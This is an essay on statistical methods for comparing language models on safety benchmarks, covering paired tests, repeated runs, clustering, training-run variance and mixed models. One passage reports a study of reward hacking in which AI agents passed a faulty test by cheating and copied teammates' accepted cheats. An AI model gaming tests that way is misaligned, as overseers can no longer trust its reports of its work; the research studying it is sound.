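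The standard design effect does not fix this either. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. The study therefore widened its intervals when comparing prompts, but not when comparing models, because all the models had answered the same prompts. It notes that applying the design effect to model comparisons would correct in the wrong direction. For A and B, the full correction would reduce z from 4.0 to 1.95, but the correct value is 3.2.

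Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the variation between requests, so run-to-run variation makes up 42% of the variance of the difference, compared with 20% of the variance of A's score alone. Going from one run to five therefore raises the paired z from 2.6 to 3.2, but the unpaired z only from 1.79 to 1.95. Wang found that in many tests of correct answers at ordinary temperatures, run-to-run variation was the larger part of the variation in a paired difference. On the 164 coding problems mentioned earlier, a paired test needs a gap of 8 points with one run, but only 2 to 4 points when scores are averaged over many runs.

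In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) used such a design to test a question-answering system for Korean policy reports. They ran 100 questions three times and compared the systems question by question. On correctness, the new system scored 0.06 higher than a simpler one on a scale from 0 to 2, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20. When the grader saw only the answers, without the record of how the system produced them, the new system scored 0.01 lower. Repeating the runs does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing what the grader sees.

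### Identical runs

Kübler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every run of an item gives the same result. Models can come close to this when the temperature is at or near zero. Suppose two models disagree on ten items, and the first does better on six of them. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.75, which is no evidence of a difference. If the evaluators run every item ten times and pool the results, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the p-value falls to 0.057. With 20 runs, the split is 120 to 80 and the p-value is 0.006. The p-value approaches zero as the number of runs grows, although the runs after the first add no information.

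One proposed test first averages each model's scores on an item over all its runs. It then randomly swaps the two models' averages on each item, many times, and counts how often the resulting gap between the models is at least as large as the observed one. The test works with fractional scores and small sets of items.

They tried it on OpenAI's test suite for its gpt-oss models, which runs each item 24 times, eight at each of three levels of reasoning effort. When they ran the same model twice, the scores differed by 0.47 points and the p-value was 0.76. When they limited how much text the model could process at once, its score fell by 7 points and the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest that 100,000 random swaps can produce.

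### Measured variation in safety tests

The harm done by pooling depends on r, which few safety evaluations report. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides some of the data needed to estimate it. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another language model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

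Those figures combine the effect of changing the temperature with random variation between runs, so the next table keeps the temperature fixed. Its last two columns are rough estimates from Larsen's published averages, for a score that records only whether each response was a refusal.

| Model | Prompts with a changed label, temperature 0 | Prompts with a changed label, temperature 1 | Approximate r, temperature 1 | Design effect, five runs |
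| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The value of 0.8 used for A and B is therefore at the upper end of this range. Some of the measured variation also comes from the grader. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5's label changed on 81 prompts, and the grader alone caused the change on at least nine of them. Larger models may behave differently.

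These estimates help narrow the p-value for the malicious coding requests in Anthropic's system card, which lay between 0.0005 and 0.27, depending on how much the ten attempts at each request varied. In an unpaired test, the gap between the two models would be significant only if r were below about 0.24, and all four estimates above are higher. A paired analysis might still find a difference.

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is right when the goal is to know whether a model will refuse a particular prompt. At temperature 1, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label only 90.3% of the time. Testing each prompt once is less of a problem for the overall violation rate, because chance makes some responses unsafe and others safe. One run per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, and the ordinary standard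 error already accounts for this random variation.

In practice the changes largely cancel, but not completely. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a safety evaluation in which the models always chose the most probable next word. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical from one repetition to the next, and the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The evaluation's main measure, a gap between two rates of harm, moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repetitions per model. A change of 0.06 would be as large as the gap between A and B. Kübler and colleagues found that the changes cancelled much more fully on a larger set of questions, none about safety. When they repeated a run at temperature zero, 331 of 25,282 scores changed, nearly all on hard mathematics problems, but the overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points.

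Grading the same item repeatedly raises the same problem as repeated runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among the judgements of each item. Ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A safety benchmark therefore gains little from a majority vote over several calls to one grader model, because the grader tends to repeat its mistakes.

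An evaluator could estimate r from a small pilot before deciding how many runs to pay for, but the estimate will be rough. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate this kind of correlation well enough to plan the main trial.

### These items or items of this kind

All of these calculations assume that the claim concerns requests of this kind in general. If it concerns only the 200 requests in the benchmark, the variation between requests no longer counts as uncertainty, because another evaluation would use the same requests. Only the luck of the runs remains. The standard error of the difference is then

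√( (σ_A² + σ_B²) / (K × n) )

which for A and B with five runs is 0.67 percentage points. The gap of six points is nine standard errors from zero.

Keller and colleagues draw this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The same 2,000 answers support "B does worse on these 200 requests" with z = 9.0 and "B does worse on requests of this kind" with z = 3.2. Both numbers are correct for the claims they accompany, but using the smaller standard error for the broader claim would be a serious mistake, because two models that are equally safe across the whole population of requests will nearly always differ slightly on any particular 200, and enough runs will detect that difference. With five runs, an analyst who used the 0.67-point standard error for the broader claim would get a false positive about 48% of the time.

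The opposite mistake is to use an interval for the broader claim when only the fixed items matter. NIST shows that the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across items, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. This mistake is safer than the first, but it can hide a real change. For example, if a developer has patched a model against 50 known attacks and wants to know whether the patch works on those 50, variation between attacks is irrelevant.

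Wang accepts the narrower kind of claim for tests such as a driving exam with published questions, but thinks most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability. Wang therefore criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Safety claims are also usually about an underlying ability.

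Anyone who does want the narrower interval needs at least two runs per item, since a single run gives no information about σ². Estimating σ² item by item is better than the common shortcut of running the whole benchmark several times and measuring how much the total score varies, because a few totals are not enough to estimate a variance well. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-toss questions answered five times each, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

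Splitting the variance can be useful even when it barely changes the standard error. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements were valid, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, argues that developers can fix failures that always occur on the same tasks but have more trouble with failures that occur on different tasks each run. If A's 10% consisted of the same 20 requests every time, its developer would know which requests to work on first.

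### Several training runs

A researcher may want to compare A, trained with a new method, to B, trained with the old one, to show that the new method produces safer models in general. But training is also partly random, so a second model trained by the same method would have a somewhat different violation rate.

More items and more runs can't reduce this uncertainty, because each training run affects all 200 requests at once. Wang points out that the item-by-item estimate of run-to-run variation is valid only if the randomness is independent across questions, which is true of the seeds used to generate answers but not of the seeds used in training. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on a sentence-completion benchmark. Two models trained by the same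 method can therefore really differ.

In the fictional example, suppose that violation rates vary between training runs of one method with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single models then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points from this variation alone. Combining this with the paired standard error of 1.9 gives 4.6, and z falls from 3.2 to 1.3. A is still safer than B, but the evidence that A's training method is better is weak. With only one training run per method, the evaluators couldn't estimate the standard deviation between runs, because the 2,000 answers contain no information about it.

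With three training runs per method, a t-test on the six violation rates has four degrees of freedom, so the gap between methods must exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant. Variation between training runs alone gives a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gap of six points would not be significant even with unlimited items. Five training runs per method would lower the gap needed for significance to about 4.4 points. Clustered standard errors are a poor substitute for the t-test with so few clusters. *GYROval* gives false positive rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters, and few safety researchers can afford to train that many models.

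### Agents that interact

Runs can also influence each other, as when a tester learns from each attempt. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts all hundred prompts as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or seed and no shared memory.

Agents that work in teams raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted usually cheated too. The study reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent means one model session that submitted work. In experiments with several rounds, each agent counts once per round. The 9,167 agents in the largest experiment are 2,292 agents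 from 12 networks, counted over four rounds.

In many of the other experiments, it is reasonable to count each session as one observation. Vaid wrote the record of teammates' work in advance, so the agents who read it could not affect one another. A typical condition had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems. Vaid's main test compares agents only with others working on the same problem and then combines the results, so differences in difficulty between problems don't distort the comparison. But it counts the six agents on a problem as six observations, so it tests whether the record changed behaviour on these 14 problems. A conclusion about programming problems in general would rest on 14 observations, one per problem. That would be plenty to detect effects as large as most of Vaid's. If a record raised cheating on all 14 problems, a sign test across the problems would give a p-value of about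 0.0001.

In the first round of one experiment with live teams, 133 of 408 agents cheated. Nobody had yet seen a teammate's work, so these agents were independent apart from sharing problems. From the second round on, everyone in a team read the same record, so a single accepted cheat could change the whole team's behaviour. The total of 408 agents is consistent with one team of 16 and two teams of four on each of 17 problems, or 51 teams in all. The article's tests group agents by problem, and its pooled regression also allows for differences between experiments and models, but neither includes a term for the team or the network.

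This matters most for the networks of 256 agents. Each had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, leaving 191 that were not planted. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% in networks where they posted warnings. With 764 agents in each condition, a test that treated the agents as independent would give a z of about 9. But those agents came from only four networks per condition, and an exact test that compares four networks with four others can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03, however large the difference.

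*GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that clustering should follow from how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatments. Vaid assigned warnings to whole networks, so the network is the unit for that comparison. Vaid seems to accept this when discussing another result. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks with tightly grouped links, and Vaid says the design "had little power to detect" such a contrast. If those figures come from the four silent networks, as their average of 30% suggests, about 380 agents were in networks of each type, and a test on individual agents would have given a p-value of about 0.02. Vaid's remark about low power makes sense only if the test compares two networks with two others.

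The networks also worked on only two programming problems. Cheating spread on the first. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

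## How can a workflow find out whether observations are independent?

To correct for shared items, related items or repeated runs, a workflow needs information about which scores are related. It could try to infer this from the scores, as it does with unequal variances, or the user could supply it. For one simple kind of dependence, inferring it from the scores is mathematically impossible.

### A shift shared by every score

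The proof comes from Christian Hennig, who also named the misspecification paradox. Hennig (2023), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, compares independent, normally distributed (Gaussian) scores with normally distributed scores in which every pair has the same positive correlation ρ. An equivalent way to write the correlated case is

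X_i = μ + Z + E_i

where μ is the true mean, E_i is a separate random error for each score, and Z is a single random shift that all the scores share. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance σ² that comes from Z.

The data contain only one draw of Z. Suppose a strict grader rates the severity of harmful answers from 0 to 100 and adds three points to every rating. The ratings then look exactly like independent ratings of a model whose true mean is three points higher. Their spread doesn't change, because every rating shifts by the same amount. Hennig proves that among datasets with the same average, the correlated scores have the same distribution as independent scores with the smaller variance (1 − ρ)σ². An analyst who doesn't know σ² can't tell that the variance is smaller than it should be.

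It follows that no estimate of ρ becomes reliable as scores accumulate, and no test can distinguish one value of ρ from another, including zero. The true mean is out of reach too. The variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

and the second term stays the same however large *n* becomes. The usual formula captures only the first term. With 200 scores and a correlation of just 0.01, the true standard error is 1.7 times the calculated one. If two equally safe models each had their own shift of this size, a nominal 5% test would declare a difference 26% of the time.

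The result depends on normal scores, the same correlation between every pair, an unknown variance and a single draw of the shift. Evaluators can change the last condition by repeating the whole evaluation with different graders and measuring how much the averages vary. But they would need quite a few graders. Hennig also shows that with a fixed number of groups, evaluators can't reliably estimate the variance between groups, however many scores each group contains.

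Yes/no scores aren't normal, but they have the same problem. Suppose a strict grader raises the chance that model A's response is marked unsafe from 10% to 13% on every request. With that grader, A's 200 scores are independent draws with a 13% chance of being unsafe, so a test of independence can't detect the grader's effect. Hennig points out that without labels or a meaningful order, the only information in a set of yes/no scores is the number of ones. Twenty unsafe scores out of 200 are consistent with independence. An analyst could detect dependence only if it made particular totals unusually likely or unlikely, and would have to name those totals in advance.

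Many things can shift a model's scores on a safety benchmark together, including the grader, the system prompt and the provider's settings on the day. If models A and B share the same shift, it cancels in the difference between them. But if the evaluators tested A in March with one version of the grader and B in June with another, the gap between the models includes the difference between the two shifts, and no check on the scores would reveal it.

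### Dependence that a program can detect

Apart from the unusual totals just mentioned, dependence is detectable only if it follows a known order or a known external variable, such as a cluster label. With labels, a program can estimate the correlation within clusters. In one version of the fictional example, the 200 items are 40 requests in five wordings each. If A's 20 failures fell at random, about four pairs of them would be wordings of the same request. Eight or more pairs would be significant at the 5% level. If A failed all five wordings of four requests, there would be 40 pairs, and the check would certainly detect the dependence.

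By an approximate calculation, this check would miss a weaker correlation of 0.1 about half the time. Ignoring that correlation would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 10% when the two models answer different requests. Like Levene's test in small samples, the check can therefore miss a violation that matters, so a pass is a poor reason to treat the wordings as unrelated.

A workflow also can't decide whether to cluster standard errors by checking whether clustering changes them. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a simulation of 100,323 observations in 100 clusters, some treated and some not. The correlations within clusters were about 0.001, which suggests that clustering hardly matters, but the standard error was 0.004 without clustering and 0.100 with it.

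The ordinary standard error was right because the population consisted of exactly these 100 clusters, and both sampling and treatment were random within that population. The treatment raised outcomes in half of the clusters and lowered them in the other half. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from thousands, these differences between clusters would have been a real source of uncertainty, and the clustered standard error would have been right. The data would look the same in both cases. Abadie and colleagues conclude that the data can show whether clustering changes the standard error, but not whether the analyst should cluster. That depends on the study's design, including whether the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample.

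The order of the scores can also show that they are dependent. The Wald–Wolfowitz test counts streaks of identical scores. If A failed all five wordings of four requests and the spreadsheet listed each request's wordings together, the 200 scores would form at most nine streaks, compared with about 37 expected by chance. Shuffling the rows would hide this evidence without making the scores more independent. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026), a statistics tutorial, suggests plotting the residuals in the order of collection to look for drift. In an AI evaluation, such a plot might show that a provider changed the model halfway through, if the evaluators kept the timestamps.

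Even a complete, ordered record may not be enough to test whether two sequences of yes/no outcomes are independent of each other. *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (Yao, 2026) proves that any test that eventually detects every kind of dependence will fail on some pair of independent sequences. On that pair, its false alarm rate keeps returning to about one half or more, however long the record grows. The proof covers a very broad class of sequences, in which dependence may appear only at ever longer time scales. Narrower assumptions can make testing possible, but as *A Spectral Boundary for Independence Learnability* (2026) notes, a finding of independence then holds only if those assumptions are true. Yao adds that reliable tests do exist for whether the outcomes within a single sequence are independent over time.

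### Similar texts and similar errors

If nobody recorded which items are related, a program could compare their wording. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. Scores for the 15 benchmarks or subsets ranged from 0.609, for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 0.896, for world history questions in MMLU. Attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool, scored between 0.726 and 0.880.

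The figures are less striking than they look because random scatter is a weak baseline. Real prompts on any subject will hardly ever spread evenly through the space of possible texts, so a value of 0.61 may mean little more than that the prompts share a subject.

Llewellyn and colleagues also built a statistical model that groups similar prompts and assumes that every prompt in a group has the same success rate. On four sets of Garak attacks, they found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of groups, so its accuracy depends on the assumption of equal success rates. The new intervals are also a problem for anyone who wants to generalise, because with their main type of embedding they were narrower than the ordinary ones in all eight combinations of attack set and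 language model, even though the method finds fewer independent samples. This seems to happen because the calculation averages over the groups it found and leaves out the uncertainty from having drawn those groups rather than others.

Prompts with similar wording don't always produce similar errors. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of 8 to 14 models, now quite old, on each of four benchmarks. The models tended to succeed or fail on the same groups of prompts, but similarity of the prompt texts helped to explain this on only one benchmark, which tested summaries of news stories. On a logic benchmark, text similarity didn't help to explain it, but people's notes on why an earlier model had failed, such as that it couldn't do the arithmetic, predicted which prompts went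 together. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Ailem and colleagues found no strong link between wording and errors, although its Hopkins statistic is 0.723.

The same is likely for harmful requests. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are close in wording, but a model may treat them quite differently. Two requests about unrelated crimes may both succeed because they use the same jailbreak. Text similarity can produce a list of possible duplicates for a person to check, but it isn't enough to determine which requests to cluster.

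### Five design questions

Asking about the design is ordinary practice in some fields. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) used the data to test several assumptions of its regression, such as linearity. It concluded without a test that the independence assumption was false, because participants could forecast the same question repeatedly.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends finding the level at which the experimental conditions are "independently re-rolled" and counting units at that level. A million data packets from one simulated network with one random seed are a million observations of one unit. In a model comparison, evaluators choose requests, wordings, runs and graders at different levels, so a workflow needs more than one question. Five would cover the problems described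 so far.

| Design question | Answer | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Did both models get the same items? | Yes | Analyse the item-by-item differences |
| | No | Compare separate samples with Welch's test |
| 2. How many runs did each item get, and could one run affect another? | Several, in fresh sessions | Average the runs of each item first |
| | Several, and they could affect one another | Count each chain of linked runs as one observation |
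| 3. Which items share a source? | None | Use items as the units |
| | Some | Cluster by source, with an exact test if there are few sources |
| 4. What was shared across runs? | The same grader, prompt and settings for both models | Limit the claim to those conditions, or repeat under others |
| | Different graders, settings or dates for each model | Repeat under the same conditions, since no analysis can separate these effects from the models |
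| 5. What population does the claim cover? | Only these items | Use only the variation between runs |
| | Other items of this kind | Use the variation between items or sources |
| | Other models trained the same way | Count each training run as one observation |

Software can fill in some of the answers if the evaluators kept good records. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removes a suffix from each prompt's identifier so that all paraphrases of a question share one name. Other answers, including the answer to question 2, differ between benchmarks. According to Kübler and colleagues, in autumn 2025 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran a 30-problem mathematics test ten times but a test with over 12,000 questions only once.

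The fictional evaluators of A and B might answer as follows. They gave both models the same 200 items, made up of 40 requests in five wordings each. They ran each item five times, each time in a fresh session, and used the same grader and system prompt for both models. They claim that B is less safe than A on other requests of this kind.

These answers lead to a single analysis, which is to average the five runs of each item, subtract A's average from B's, and cluster the differences by request. If the disagreements follow the pattern used earlier and the violation rates are still 10% and 16%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points and the p-value is 0.06. Other answers would give very different results from the same rates.

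| Answers | Units | Standard error (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions asked | 1,000 answers per model | 1.5 | 0.00006 |
| Different items for each model, all unrelated | 200 item averages per model | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| Same items, all unrelated | 200 differences | 1.9 | 0.001 |
| Same items, from 40 requests | 40 clusters of differences | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| Same items, claim limited to these 200 | Runs | 0.67 | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |
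| Claim about two training methods | Training runs | Can't be estimated | None |

The last row has no result because the evaluators have only one trained copy of each model. A workflow that includes the fifth question can stop there and explain what is missing, whereas a program given only the scores will print a p-value anyway. The questions depend on honest and informed answers, and a user who doesn't know that the wordings came from 40 requests will get the result in the row with a p-value of 0.001.

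### A workflow from psychology

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) covers many of the same topics. Its workflow has six stages, from defining the research goal to reporting the results, and the fifth includes a step for non-independent data. Like the five questions, the workflow separates this step from checks of normality and equal variances.

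In this step, researchers distinguish three levels. The unit of observation is one response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researchers sampled or manipulated independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which they draw the conclusion. If a researcher queries each model 20 times and averages the results, the unit of analysis is the model, although each model has 20 observations. Lin then matches patterns of dependence to methods such as averaging, regression with cluster effects and resampling whole clusters. When two models answer the same items, the recommended analysis is the paired difference, with clustered standard errors if the items come in groups. The five questions led to the same analysis for A and B.

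A beginner might have trouble reaching it. Lin says that in a comparison of several models, the experimental unit is the model. A and B would then be two observations, and with fewer than five models the workflow treats results as essentially descriptive. That advice is sensible for a claim about language models in general, but researchers can still test whether these two models differ on a wider set of requests. The option to generalise across items instead appears only in the workflow's guidance on choosing a method. Asking first what population the claim covers would avoid the confusion.

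The non-independence step also has no counterpart to question 4. Lin covers shared prompts, settings and model versions in other stages, as possible confounds to control, document and vary. Given Hennig's result, they may well fit better there, because the remedy is to collect more data under different conditions rather than to choose another test.

### Whole-benchmark runs in SafeLLM4SE

A workflow can include a good question and still let the user give an answer that doesn't fit the claim. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) presents a method and software package for comparing language models on programming tasks. The user first decides whether the samples are paired or independent. The default for independent samples is the Mann–Whitney test with a bootstrap interval, and for paired samples it is normally the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs.

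In the worked example, a Gemini model attempted all 164 HumanEval problems 30 times and a smaller Qwen model attempted them 67 times, both at a high temperature. Each complete run counted as one observation. Gemini solved 93.35% of the problems on average and Qwen solved 82.38%, a gap of 10.97 points (95% interval 10.3 to 11.6).

Ortin treats the 30 scores and the 67 scores as independent samples because nothing links a particular Gemini run to a particular Qwen run. This is sound for a claim about average performance on these 164 problems. The problems are fixed, so the scores vary only because of randomness in each run, and that randomness is independent between runs. Ortin states that the intervals for each model's average cover repeated runs of the fixed set.

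The same interval would be far too narrow for a claim about programming problems in general. All 97 runs used the same problems, so an unusually easy selection would raise every score a model got. This is a shared shift of the kind Hennig describes, and no analysis of the 97 scores could detect it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much wider the interval should be. Gemini's scores on single problems have a total variance of about 0.062, from the formula p(1 − p). The variation between its complete runs implies that 0.020 of this comes from chance in individual runs, which leaves 0.042 for differences between problems, compared with 0.077 for Qwen. If the two models' long-run success rates on the problems were uncorrelated, the standard error for the broader claim would be 2.7 points, compared with 0.32 for the fixed set. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 2.0.

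Gemini's 11-point lead is large enough to hold both on the fixed set of problems and for problems in general. A two-point gap would be about six standard errors from zero on the fixed set but only about one for problems in general. The package adds runs until the interval for each model's average is narrow enough (one percentage point wide in this example), but extra runs only make the result for the fixed set more precise.

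With five complete runs each of A and B, the package would compare five violation rates near 10% with five near 16%. The two sets would almost certainly not overlap, which would make the exact Mann–Whitney p-value 2/252, or about 0.008. That is fair evidence that B does worse on these 200 items, but the p-value for other requests of this kind is still 0.06.

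## Do regression and Bayesian models make separate checks unnecessary?

A single regression can account for shared items, related items and repeated runs, with a term for each. This makes some checks unnecessary, including most tests for equal variances. But the analyst has to choose the terms, which requires the answers to the five design questions. If the analyst omits a necessary term, the software still produces a result, and the usual diagnostics rarely reveal the problem.

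### Ordinary regression and its diagnostics

Regressing all 400 scores of the fictional models A and B on a column that marks the model reproduces Student's t-test, as shown earlier, so it needs independent errors with the same variance for both models, and enough items for the average to be roughly normal. Analysts usually check these conditions by looking at the residuals (the scores minus the fitted values). A's residuals are 0.9 for its 20 unsafe responses and −0.1 for the other 180, and B's are 0.84 and −0.16. A plot of them shows only these four values. But for costs or severity ratings, the same plot can show extreme values or a wider spread for one model.

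The Breusch–Pagan test checks for unequal variances by regressing the squared residuals on the predictors. For A and B, the original version, which assumes normal errors, gives a p-value of 0.005. A later version without that assumption gives 0.07, the same p-value as the main test, because the variance of yes/no scores depends on the violation rate.

The Breusch–Pagan test becomes uninformative when the analyst adds an effect for each item, which turns this regression into the paired t-test. The two residuals on an item are then exact opposites, so their squares are equal. The p-value is 1 if the test uses only the model column, and below 10⁻¹⁴ if it uses every predictor, including the items. Any set of scores on 200 shared items gives these same results, unless the squared residuals are all equal.

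Neither the plot nor the test can reveal that the regression ignores clustering. Suppose again that the 200 items are 40 requests in five wordings each. A could fail 20 items by failing all five wordings of four requests or one wording of each of 20 requests. The simple regression has the same residuals in both cases, 20 of 0.9 and 180 of −0.1, but A's clustered standard error is 4.7 percentage points in the first case and 1.6 in the second. A plot of the residuals by request would show the difference, but only if someone has recorded which wordings belong to the same request.

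*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, rejects ordinary regression because the same models answered the same datasets in many prompt formats. It instead gives each combination of model and dataset its own random effect. This decision could be made before any scores were available.

### Robust standard errors

Robust standard errors change the estimate of the slope's uncertainty but not the slope itself. The basic kind uses each row's squared residual instead of one pooled variance. In a comparison of two models, a common version gives exactly the standard error of Welch's test, so it allows for unequal variances but still treats all rows as independent.

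The cluster-robust standard error adds up the residuals in each cluster before squaring the totals, as in Miller's formula. The analyst must tell the software which column identifies the clusters, and this choice can matter more than anything else in the regression. For A and B, the ordinary standard error of the gap is 3.4 points. Clustering by item groups A's and B's scores on the same item and gives the paired standard error of 2.3 points. If the disagreements follow the pattern used earlier, clustering by the 40 original requests gives 3.4 points again. An analyst who mistakenly clusters by model gets a standard error of zero, because each model's residuals add up to zero.

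*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters at random, also tends to underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and that some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. If a benchmark has a single source in each category, no method can estimate the variation between sources from its scores. Chandrahas's software library uses the cluster bootstrap for repeated runs and for questions about a shared passage, so its intervals may also be too narrow on small benchmarks.

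### A logistic mixed model

A mixed model gives items or other clusters their own random effects. For yes/no scores, the usual choice is a logistic mixed model, also called a generalized linear mixed model or GLMM. Let y be 1 if model *m* responds unsafely to item *i* on run *k*. Then

logit P(y_imk = 1) = α + β_m + u_i + v_im

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that u and v come from normal distributions with mean zero, and it estimates the variances of those distributions.

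| Term | What it absorbs |
| --- | --- |
| α | Model A's log-odds of an unsafe response on a typical item |
| β_m | Model *m*'s overall difference from A (zero for A itself) |
| u_i | How likely item *i* is to draw an unsafe response from either model |
| v_im | Model *m*'s particular weakness or strength on item *i* |
| The random draw of y | The luck of run *k* |

The u term accounts for pairing, and the v term stops the analysis from counting repeated runs as new items. If the items are rewordings, the equation also needs an effect for each original request and another for each combination of request and model. The combination effect matters more for a comparison, because both models share the request effect, which largely cancels out.

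With one run per item, the data can't separate v from random variation between runs, so the analyst leaves v out. For A and B, the estimate of β then depends only on the 22 items where the models disagree. The odds ratio is 17/5 = 3.4, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.2 and a p-value of 0.016, close to the 0.017 from the exact McNemar test. The overall violation rates of 10% and 16% give an odds ratio of only 1.7. Both are correct, but 3.4 describes how the odds change on a given item, while 1.7 compares the averages over all items. A reader who takes 3.4 for the ratio of the overall odds will greatly overestimate the difference.

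### The cost of a missing term

Leaving out v makes the standard error much too small when there are several runs per item. The arithmetic is simpler in the linear version of the model, which uses scores instead of log-odds. With five runs per item and the variances used earlier, a mixed model that includes only u gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the gap between A and B, when the correct figure is 1.9. If A and B were equally safe, this model would produce a false positive about 35% of the time. An unpaired test that pools all the answers and ignores the items would produce one only 11% of the time.

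An analyst can easily make this mistake while thinking the mixed model accounts for repeated runs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares results with and without web search on benchmarks that include SafetyBench. It reports one random term, an intercept for each prompt, "to account for repeated observations of the same prompt". If search helps on some prompts and hurts on others, this model will understate the uncertainty about the average effect of search on new prompts.

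*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked several language models the same yes/no questions about 200 papers. Its equation has an effect for each language model, each question and each paper, but none for each combination of question and paper, which tends to hide differences between models. It also has no term for a model's particular trouble with one paper, which tends to exaggerate differences. The study found no strong evidence that four of the models differed from its baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it is unclear how much either omission contributed to this result.

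*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) avoids the problem by including terms for every combination of system, item and judge (its name for the grader), plus a term for the run. It used three runs per combination because a single run would leave the interaction between system, item and judge indistinguishable from noise. Its judge terms cover the kind of shared shift that extra items can't reduce. Estimating so many variances is difficult, though. The study could estimate the smallest detectable difference between systems to within about 7%, but its uncertainty about the variance between systems was larger than the estimate.

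### NIST's comparison of methods

The largest test of mixed models on benchmark data is Keller and colleagues' February 2026 report for NIST, which covers 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's overview compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The first is a simple average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. The second, the regression-free method, uses several runs per item but doesn't fit a regression. The third is a logistic mixed model.

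| Method | Intervals for these items only | Intervals for items of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | The narrowest |

The estimates were similar, so the benefit of the mixed model was greater precision. It achieves this by making more assumptions, and NIST says the model must be "well specified". The number of language models probably also helped, since all 22 are used to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, lists many models and a benchmark that is not very large among the conditions that favour the method. A comparison of only A and B would gain less precision.

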